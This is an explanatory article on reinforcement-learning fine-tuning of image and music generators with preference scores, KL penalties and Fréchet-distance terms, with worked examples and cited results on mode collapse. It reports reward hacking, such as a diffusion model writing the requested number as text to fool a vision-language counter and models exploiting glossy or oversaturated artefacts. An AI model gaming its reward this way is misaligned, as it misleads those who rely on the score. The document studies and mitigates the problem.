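# Combining preference rewards with a distribution-matching term in reinforcement learning for generative models

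## Background: generators, preference scores and the Fréchet distance

Image, audio and video generators are machine-learning models that create their output from random noise, usually together with a text prompt or a class label. Developers first train them to imitate a large collection of existing material. Many developers then fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces samples, another program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring samples more likely. The score often comes from a preference model, a network trained on human choices between outputs.

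A score of this kind is a sample-level reward, because it depends on only one output. Some researchers add a distribution-level term, which depends on a set of outputs and usually compares that set with a reference set, such as real photographs. The best-known measure for this comparison is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

### How the generators produce a sample

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in small steps. Developers gradually add noise to real images and train a network to remove it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes a sampler that starts with an array of pure Gaussian noise. At each step, the network predicts the average of a slightly cleaner version, and the sampler draws the next version from a normal distribution around that average, with a variance fixed for that step. Black and colleagues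 used 50 steps.

Flow-matching models instead learn to predict a velocity, the direction from an image to noise. Developers mix a real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ and train the network to predict $x_1 - x_0$. To generate an image, the model starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards to $t=0$. Only the initial noise is random in the standard procedure, so the same seed and prompt always give the same image.

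Autoregressive image models work much like language models. A tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed codebook, and a Transformer predicts each code from the codes before it and from the label or prompt. To make an image, the model samples one code at a time, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026) fine-tuned models of this type with a codebook of 16,384 entries.

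Many generators also use classifier-free guidance (CFG). At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them as $w \times$ (with prompt) $+\,(1-w) \times$ (without prompt). A guidance scale $w$ of 1 switches guidance off. Larger values make the output follow the prompt more closely but generally reduce variety. The extra prediction roughly doubles the computation. The scale varies widely between experiments (Black and colleagues used 5.0, Baran and colleagues 1.5), so a comparison between two models should state it for both.

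### One reward at the end

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given state. Black and colleagues apply this to diffusion by treating every denoising step as an action. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scoring program rates the finished picture.

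The training method needs the probability that the model assigns to its output. This cannot be computed exactly for a finished diffusion image, but the step-by-step view lets the method use the probability of each denoising step instead. That probability is easy to compute because each step is a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance.

Autoregressive models need less adaptation. The state is the prompt or label plus the codes so far, the action is the next code, and the probability of the whole image is the product of the probabilities of its codes.

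Flow-matching models generate images deterministically, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to explore once the seed is fixed. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the deterministic path with a random one that, in theory, has the same distribution of images at every moment. Each step then becomes a draw from a normal distribution, as in diffusion. In a test on rendering text inside images, adding too little noise slowed learning, while adding far too much degraded the images until the reward fell to zero. The paper also found that training on rough 10-step samples, while keeping the usual 40 steps for final generation, made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

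*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods that skip the steps and treat the finished sample as a single action. These methods use the model's ordinary training loss on that sample as a stand-in for its log-probability. They still receive one reward per finished sample.

### A GRPO update, step by step

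If an image gets a raw reward of 0.28, whether the model should produce more or fewer images like it depends on the model's other outputs for the same prompt. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train an extra network to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in language models, uses the average reward of a group of samples instead.

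Suppose the model draws four images for the prompt "a red bicycle" and the scoring program returns 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32. The mean is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.045. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The four advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training then changes the network's parameters to make the steps leading to the third and fourth images more probable and those leading to the first and second less probable. The first and fourth images each have three times as much influence as the second or third. Every step in generating an image receives the same advantage, because the reward does not measure each step's contribution.

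To limit the size of the change, the method multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. Black and colleagues also used this technique, called clipping, and needed a band of only 0.0001 on either side, which is very small for reinforcement learning.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. If the four bicycles had scored 0.2600, 0.2604, 0.2608 and 0.2612, their advantages would have been the same as before, although the differences are a hundred times smaller and may be noise in the scoring program. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division gives extra influence to questions that a language model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Some researchers therefore leave out the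 division, which reduces the influence of the rare correct answer to a hard question.

The comparison group also varies. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation for each of up to 398 prompts. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained on millions of prompts. Keeping separate statistics for each prompt was impractical, so they normalized over each training batch. An image in such a batch can get a positive advantage just because its prompt was easy.

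### The KL penalty

Most recipes also charge the model for moving away from its pretrained version. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a strength $\beta$ sets its price:

$$\text{maximize} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained one. The divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the fine-tuned model's samples. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the fine-tuned model often produces samples that the pretrained model rarely would.

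Passaro and colleagues give the optimal solution to this problem as $p^\star(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. If the pretrained model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model with $\beta = 0.1$ produces the higher-reward image about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is about 148. A weak penalty therefore lets the model concentrate heavily on images that score only slightly higher. A stronger penalty limits this concentration, but also limits the gain in reward.

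GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss rather than to the reward, so the penalty does not enter the advantages. For diffusion and flow models, the usual version compares the two models at each step and penalizes the squared difference between their predictions. Passaro and colleagues point out that this constrains the path from noise to image, so a change of path is penalized even when the distribution of finished images stays the same. When the steps are suitably weighted, the penalty is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' finished outputs, so it controls those outputs indirectly.

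### What the scores measure

Four scores recur in this field. They differ in what their developers trained them on and in the range of numbers they return.

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text, and it is not trained on human preferences. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web so that the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed the score for grading captions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values replaced by zero, multiplied by 2.5. The multiplication stretches the cosine's range, which in practice is about 0 to 0.4. Some researchers leave it out, so published values cluster around either 0.75 or 0.3, as *Faster Diffusion* (2023) explains. Both conventions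 rank images identically, but their values are not directly comparable.

CLIP's score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, but *Human Preference Score* (2023) found it insensitive to aesthetic quality and addressed this by training CLIP further on human choices. The successor to that paper's score, HPSv2, also builds on CLIP and gives a single number for an image and its prompt. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), HPSv2 predicted the preferred image in 98.8% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the older model GLIDE, but in 73.8% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with DALL-E 2. This suggests that the score is more reliable for some comparisons than for others.

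Zhang and colleagues report that ImageReward learned from 137,000 pairs of expert judgments on images made from real users' prompts. It too takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. In their experiments, fine-tuning raised Stable Diffusion 2's average ImageReward score on one set of user prompts from 0.17 to 0.845.

PickScore was trained on a large set of pairwise comparisons, in which people chose between images generated from the same prompt. It gives each image a single score that reflects both how well the image matches the prompt and its visual quality. Typical scores are much larger than ImageReward's. Liu and colleagues measured 21.72 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before fine-tuning and 23.31 after training with a KL penalty. A one-point gain therefore means quite different things on the two scales, and anyone who adds such scores together has to account for the difference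 in scale.

HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore all learned to rank one image above another, which suits GRPO because it compares outputs within a group. Each model scores one image at a time, so a hundred copies of a popular picture would all receive the same high score.

### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward stands for, or while harming it. Black and colleagues saw this when they trained a diffusion model on prompts that asked for a given number of animals. The reward came from a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words. The generator began to write the number into the picture instead of learning to draw that many animals. One result showed eight turtles under the text "sixx ttutttas". The reward went up because the vision-language model read the lettering as the requested number.

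Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which many prompts or random seeds give nearly identical outputs. Liu and colleagues saw it when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty. The pictures converged on one style, and different seeds for the same prompt produced almost the same image. Each picture could still look good on its own, so an observer had to compare several to notice the problem.

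### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance performs that kind of comparison on a whole set. For the Inception version, FID, the evaluator passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the list of internal values, or features, that it computes for each image. The evaluator then calculates the mean and covariance of these features for the generated set ($\mu, \Sigma$) and for the reference set ($\mu_r, \Sigma_r$). The distance is:

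$$\text{FD} = \|\mu - \mu_r\|^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma_r - 2\left(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first part grows when the generated images differ from the reference on average, and the second grows when their features vary too little, too much or in the wrong combinations. Lower is better, and the distance is zero when the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

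With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_r)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Generated outputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean and spread as the reference | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right average, half the spread | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Always the single most typical value | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
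| Right spread, shifted upwards | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Each sample from the model that always outputs 0 is plausible on its own, and a preference model that favours typical outputs would give it the highest score. The Fréchet distance is still 1, entirely because the samples have no spread. A model with the right spread but a shifted mean can also have a distance of 1, so the distance alone does not identify the fault.

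Baran and colleagues train with a simplified version that applies the one-feature formula to each Inception feature separately and adds up the results. It ignores correlations between features and takes much less computation. Both versions describe a set of images, so neither directly gives a single image a reward.

Evaluators often report precision and recall alongside FID. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall within the region occupied by the reference images, and it indicates how realistic the samples are. Recall is the share of reference images whose features fall within the region occupied by the generated images, and it indicates mode coverage, or how much of the reference variety the model still produces. A model that repeats one realistic photograph would score very high on precision and close to zero on recall.

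The Inception Score uses no reference set. It is high when the Inception classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. A generator that makes only one excellent image of each class can therefore get a high score without any variety within a class.

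## Why preference scores alone narrow what a model produces

Reinforcement learning trains a generative model to increase the average reward of its outputs. When a preference model scores each output separately, variety adds nothing to that average, and the generative model can maximize it by always producing the highest-scoring output. Training can therefore narrow the generative model's outputs even when the scores accurately reflect people's preferences.

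### Why the average reward favours one kind of output

Suppose that, for the prompt "a lighthouse", a pretrained model produces photographs 50% of the time, paintings 30% and sketches 20%. The preference model gives every photograph a reward of 1.0, every painting 0.8 and every sketch 0.5, so the average reward is 0.84.

The general formula for this average is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x)$$

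Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model produces output $x$, and $r(x)$ is the score of that output. Passaro and colleagues describe the expected reward as linear in the model's distribution because it is the sum of each output's probability times its fixed score. Moving one percentage point of the output from sketches to photographs adds 0.005 to the average score, whether photographs make up 50% of the output or 95%. The average therefore keeps rising until it reaches 1.0, when the model produces only photographs.

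Training on a preference score can eliminate one kind of output even when the score favors no other kind. If photographs and paintings both scored 1.0, any mixture of the two would have the same average score, but training could still make the model drop one of them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified version of language-model training in which every answer either passes or fails a check. If one type of correct answer starts out more probable than the others, the idealized updates eventually give it all the probability. The analysis attributes this to the way training updates the model, and it leaves out KL penalties and clipping.

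### What a KL penalty changes

Applying the formula $p^\star(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ to the lighthouse images shows how much variety a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ preserves. For $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the share of photographs by $e^{1.0}$, the share of paintings by $e^{0.8}$ and the share of sketches by $e^{0.5}$. The results are 1.36, 0.67 and 0.33, and dividing each by their total, 2.36, gives the new shares.

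| Model | Photographs | Paintings | Sketches | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Ideal result with β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Ideal result with β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.075 | 0.0025 | 0.98 |
| Ideal result without a penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, sketches fall from one image in five to one in 400, but they never vanish completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows formally that the ideal distribution assigns some probability to everything the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This guarantee is weak in practice, because a batch of 64 lighthouse images from the $\beta = 0.1$ model has only about a 15% chance of including a sketch.

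The penalty is weak here because kinds of images that the fine-tuned model has stopped producing add nothing to the KL divergence. A model that makes only photographs has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.5)$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.069, while the average reward rises by 0.16. After the penalty, this complete collapse scores 0.931, just 0.008 below the ideal distribution's 0.939 and well above the pretrained model's 0.84. With $\beta = 1$, it would score only 0.31.

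*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing it, which raises the reward most for rare outcomes. The model should then produce outcomes in proportion to their original rewards, or about 43%, 35% and 22% for the lighthouses. This is harder to apply to diffusion models because the exact probability of a finished image is unavailable.

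These calculations also assume that training reaches the ideal distribution. According to the formula, outputs with equal scores should keep their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested training with a pass/fail reward on eight randomly generated base models, all very small models that predict each symbol from the one before it. In all eight cases, the share of valid outputs approached 100% while entropy, a measure of variety, fell towards zero. The trained models also moved away from the target distribution. Other models of the same type came much closer to the target, but the one optimized for coverage produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. Image generators are far larger, so these figures do not carry over to them directly.

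GRPO can weaken the penalty further because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. As the scores in a group move closer together, this division keeps the advantages as large as before while $\beta$ stays fixed, so the penalty has less influence relative to the differences in score.

### Errors in the score and loss of variety

A fine-tuned model can get worse while its reward rises, either because the preference model gives high scores to images that people dislike or because the generator concentrates on a few kinds of image that people like.

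A small error in the preference model can have a large effect. Suppose one lighthouse in 1,000 has a strange glossy texture that people dislike, but the preference model gives it a score of 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal fine-tuned model produces this texture about 0.2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 21% of the time.

A generator can concentrate on one kind of output even when the preference model is accurate. If 60% of people prefer a photograph of a lighthouse and 40% prefer a sketch of one, an accurate preference model gives the photograph a higher score. Without a penalty, a generator that maximizes this score makes no sketches, although 40% of people would have chosen one.

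A more accurate preference model would lower the score of the glossy texture, but it would not bring back the sketches. A distribution-level term could help with both faults, since a suitable reference set contains few glossy images and many kinds of lighthouse. The term can penalize the texture only if the features it uses differ between glossy and normal images.

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) studied errors in the score and compared reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image greatly changes a classifier's output. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured the "sharpness" of the score, meaning how far it drops when an image changes slightly in the most damaging direction. Greater sharpness correlated with lower PickScore (−0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669) values, which they used as substitutes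 for human judgment.

Sharpness and image quality may both change during training, so the correlations alone do not show a cause. Kim and Sim provide more direct evidence by replacing each image's score with an estimate of the lowest score among very similar images. Training on the original score raised HPS v2.1 but lowered other scores and visual quality. Training on the estimate improved all the scores they tracked.

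Their training method gives the generator direct access to the score's gradient, which is the direction of change in the image that raises the score fastest. GRPO uses only the score. Zhang and colleagues suggested that direct access to the gradient makes reward hacking more likely, so the problem may be less severe with GRPO.

### An ImageNet model trained on ImageReward

In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show both faults in one model. They started with SiT-XL/2, a flow-based generator that produces images from the class labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageReward needs a text prompt, so they used "an image of" followed by the class name. They then trained the generator until its reward stopped rising.

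Training the finished SiT-XL/2 model on ImageReward raised its FID from 8.30 to 34.26. Li and colleagues list an FID of 17.20 for SiT-XL/2 after 400,000 steps of its original training, and 8.30 after 7 million. By this measure, training on ImageReward left the model further from real photographs than it had been after 400,000 steps.

In the fine-tuned model's sample images, different initial noises produced very similar pictures, many with strange rainbow patterns. The original model's outputs were more varied, though they also had defects, including garbled text, distorted objects and darkened corners. Both the rainbow patterns and the lost variety may have affected the FID, but the score alone cannot separate their effects.

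The result comes from a rather extreme case, because Li and colleagues trained until the reward levelled off and list a KL strength of zero among their reinforcement learning settings. A developer who stopped earlier or used a KL penalty might see less damage. A class name is also less detailed than most of the user prompts behind ImageReward's training data. Training the same generator on FID itself lowered FID to 5.77, although a model is expected to improve on the measure it is trained on.

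### Preference mode collapse in a text-to-image model

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss of variety separately. It uses "preference mode collapse" to mean that a model trained on human preferences settles on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs, such as a single style or overexposed images.

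Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally between four aspects of an image:

- **Faces:** the prompts ask for people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network measures how similar the generated faces are to one another, so lower is better.
- **Style:** the prompts name 27 styles of art. The score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images cover, relative to a separate set of real paintings.
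- **Layout:** the prompts ask for two to five objects of a given type. An object detector finds them, and the score is higher when their positions differ between images made from the same prompt.
- **Tone:** the prompts ask for particular levels of brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of these three properties across the images.

Most of these prompts specify the desired variety, so a low score can mean that the model failed to follow an instruction. That is a different problem from producing similar images each time the same prompt is run. Only the layout score compares images made from the same prompt.

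Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the text-to-image model FLUX.1 Dev with HPS-v2.1, a version of HPSv2, as the reward. They used their own method, D2-Align, and two GRPO methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which they ran for 300 steps each. They repeated the training with CLIPScore added to the reward.

| Model and training reward | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
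|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before fine-tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D2-Align, HPS-v2.1 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 + CLIPScore | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 + CLIPScore | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

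With HPS-v2.1 alone, both GRPO methods raised that score and reduced all four kinds of variety. Flow-GRPO had the highest score and the least variety, with about a quarter of the original model's style coverage. Both methods also lowered FLUX's accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects, from 0.663 before training to 0.522 after DanceGRPO and 0.517 after Flow-GRPO.

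Human judgments agreed with the variety scores. Twenty evaluators compared sets of images and chose the model whose images best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

#### How D2-Align corrects the score

Chen and colleagues blame the collapse on biases in the preference model. They noticed that HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. D2-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned correction.

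Like CLIP, HPS-v2.1 compares a prompt's vector with an image's. D2-Align changes the prompt's vector in two stages:

1. It keeps the generator fixed and learns a correction vector $b$. Adding $b$ to the prompt's vector $e$ and rescaling gives $e_+$, and subtracting it gives $e_-$. The corrected prompt vector is $e_- + \omega(e_+ - e_-)$, with $\omega = 1.5$. Over 3,000 steps, training adjusts $b$ so that the fixed generator's images score as highly as possible.
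2. It keeps $b$ fixed and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

The first stage moves the prompt's vector towards images the pretrained generator already makes. This may partly explain why the method preserves variety, since the corrected score would then be higher for images similar to that generator's own.

D2-Align did better than the original FLUX on all four variety scores. In a separate test with 100 prompts, evaluators choosing among five models preferred D2-Align's images 48.2% of the time.

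The comparison with the GRPO methods is not entirely fair. D2-Align trained the generator for 20 steps instead of 300 and finished with a lower HPS-v2.1 score, and a model optimized less towards a score normally keeps more variety. This probably does not explain the whole difference in variety, because Flow-GRPO with CLIPScore also finished at 0.343 on HPS-v2.1 but was less varied than D2-Align on all four measures.

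Chen and colleagues also used the learned correction in DanceGRPO and kept its other training settings. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, and face similarity fell from 0.348 to 0.278. The HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, slightly above the untrained model's 0.310. Much of the gain in variety could therefore come from optimizing the original score less strongly.

The corrected score is still computed for each image separately, so its average is linear in the model's distribution. The generator could therefore eventually concentrate on the images with the highest corrected scores. Twenty training steps are too few to test this.

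### Whether several scores can check each other

Developers often combine several scores, hoping that each will offset errors in the others. A weighted sum of sample-level rewards is still a sample-level reward, so the argument about linearity applies to it too.

Suppose a second preference model gives the lighthouse photographs 0.6, the paintings 0.9 and the sketches 0.7. The average of the two scores is 0.8 for photographs, 0.85 for paintings and 0.6 for sketches. Without a KL penalty, the ideal model now produces only paintings. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces about 49% photographs, 48% paintings and 3% sketches, which is much more varied than the 92% photographs under the first score alone. Combining scores can therefore help when they disagree, because averaging then reduces the differences between the options. It does not help with an artefact that all the scores rate highly.

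The results for FLUX fit this pattern. Adding CLIPScore to the reward improved all four of Flow-GRPO's variety scores, but style, layout and tone remained below their levels before fine-tuning. For DanceGRPO, style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108. HPS-v2.1 scores were lower with the combined reward, so weaker optimization of HPS-v2.1 may account for part of the improvement in variety.

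Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined combined rewards more directly. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate images, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPSv2, which the paper calls HPS
- GDino, which uses an object detector to check for the requested objects
- ORM, a multimodal language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt
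- HPS and GDino together

Each reward, used alone, mainly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but made the model worse at including the right objects, and its images became oversaturated. Training on GDino or ORM improved the match with the prompt but lowered aesthetic scores and made the scenes simpler. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the images still looked oversaturated and unrealistic.

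Training with each of the four rewards also produced structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one normal image and one containing an artefact. They counted how often each score rated the normal image higher, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give 50%.

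ImageReward did best among the existing scores, at 68%, compared with 58% for GDino, 56% for ORM, 53% for HPS and 42% for one aesthetic score. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. Adding HPS and GDino does little to discourage artefacts if neither detects them reliably.

#### Adding a score for artefacts

Hong and colleagues responded with ArtifactReward, which uses an existing vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The model is given this as a yes-or-no question, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "no" relative to "yes". An automatic procedure improved the question using about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. It repeatedly examined wrong answers, rewrote the wording and kept the best versions. ArtifactReward gave the normal image the higher reward in 80% of the test pairs.

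They then added it to the existing rewards and retrained Janus-Pro. The table gives results for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the images. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines four rewards, including HPS, GDino and ORM.

| Training reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetic score without it | Aesthetic score with it |
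|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.6115 | 0.5470 |
| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.4395 | 0.5065 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5060 | 0.5095 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5960 | 0.5210 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 | 0.5580 | 0.5675 | 0.5195 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, including T2I-R1, so even that model's four combined rewards had left many artefacts uncorrected. Aesthetic scores fell in the three reward setups that include HPS, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The larger, 7-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern. Training it on HPS alone reduced realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.6605.

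ArtifactReward helps correct a specific error in the scores it supplements but, like them, doesn't measure variety. Hong and colleagues tracked aesthetic quality, realism and agreement with the prompt, and none of their measures compared a model's images with one another.

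## Choosing a distribution measure and a reference set

A developer who adds a distribution-level term to a preference score has to choose the features, the reference set and the measure, and decide whether to apply it to all prompts together or to each prompt separately.

### Features

A distribution measure can detect only differences that appear in its features. FID's 2,048 Inception features come from a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so FID responds strongly to image content that resembles one of those classes.

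According to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found in 2023 that FID depends on how the classes in a set of images line up with ImageNet's, which can mislead evaluators on portrait sets such as FFHQ. ImageNet has no class for human faces, so the features of a portrait may reflect a hat or a tie more than the face. *FeaTok* (2026) cites the same work for the claim that a developer can exploit this sensitivity to lower FID substantially without improving the images.

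In 2023, Stein and colleagues compared FID with human judgments and found that diffusion models' portraits scored worse on FID than with human judges. According to Passaro and colleagues, they recommended features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without class labels. Many researchers now report a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features alongside FID. Li and colleagues, for example, trained SiT-XL/2 on Inception features and used DINOv2 as a check. The DINOv2 distance fell from 230.39 to 164.88, so the improvement extended beyond the features used in training.

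DINOv2 and CLIP cover a wider range of content than Inception, but they share some of its weaknesses. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that recognition networks learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, because a blurred image of a dog must still be classified as a dog. People notice those differences easily. Most of these networks also average their features over the whole image. Inception-v3 averages over an 8 × 8 grid, so each position contributes only 1/64 of the average. A distribution-level term may therefore do little to correct a duplicated limb or a distorted tennis racket.

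Results can also depend heavily on the choice of network. In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text-to-music diffusion model with 20 rewards, including Fréchet distances on two kinds of audio features. Some features came from CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text, which produces 512 numbers for each excerpt, and others from the music generator's own compression network, which produces only 32 numbers for each much shorter piece of audio.

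One model was trained to reduce the distance between its music and a licensed music collection, using the 32-number features. Across 1,000 random subsets of 40 songs, it had a lower distance than the original model in 70.5% of subsets when measured with the training features, but in only 1.0% when measured with CLAP. These percentages show how often the trained model had the lower distance, not the size of the difference, so it may have been only slightly worse under CLAP, though very consistently.

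Using several networks reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) proposes dividing a generator's Fréchet distance by the distance that real validation images get in the same feature space, and combining these ratios across several networks. Real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. The paper proposes the new measure because some generators now score lower than that, although people can still easily tell their images from real photographs. With a more varied set of networks, the same generators score considerably worse than real images. The drawback is that every output has to go through every network.

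A developer can also compare images without a separate network. Passaro and colleagues compare latents, the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates images. This saves computation, but distances between latents may not match the differences people see. For example, moving an object slightly to one side may change many latent values even though the picture looks much the same to a viewer.

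### The Fréchet distance and its variants

With 2,048 features, the full Fréchet distance requires computing about 2.1 million separate variances and covariances and the square root of a large matrix. Baran and colleagues use a simplified version, the diagonal Fréchet distance, which needs only 2,048 means and 2,048 standard deviations.

The diagonal version doesn't detect changes in the correlations between features. Suppose one feature measures brightness and another measures how blue an image is. Both have variance 1, and in the reference set they are uncorrelated. If the generator starts making nearly all its bright images blue, so that the correlation rises to 0.9, the full distance rises to about 0.61 while the diagonal distance stays at 0.

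#### The Gaussian assumption

Both versions compare only means and covariances, which fully describe a distribution only if it is Gaussian (normal). Suppose the reference is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator produces +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The generated values also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0 even though the generator produces only two values.

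*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two-value generator, the average squared movement is about 0.40. The Fréchet distance is never larger than this true value, but it can be much smaller, as it is here.

Jayasumana and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Inception features of standard image collections fail statistical tests for normality, as *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) recounts. The Fréchet distance can still detect real changes in the features' mean or covariance, but because the features are not Gaussian, a low value cannot rule out a loss of variety.

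A developer can't tell from a high Fréchet distance alone what has gone wrong. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* splits the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, and these contributions add up exactly to the total. The developer can then look at images that differ along the directions that contribute most.

#### Sample size

Evaluators estimate the means and covariances from a limited number of images, and errors in these estimates tend to make the distance too large, so even a perfect generator gets a distance above 0. If each of the 2,048 features has variance 1, the mean of 64 images lies at an average squared distance of 2,048/64 = 32 from the true mean. With 50,000 images, this error is only about 0.04. Errors in the covariances add to the distance, because 64 images can vary in at most 63 independent directions and the estimated variance in the remaining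 directions is 0.

This explains why Passaro and colleagues report drift values above 100. They calculate FID separately for each prompt from 64 images, and they warn that these values are meaningful only relative to one another.

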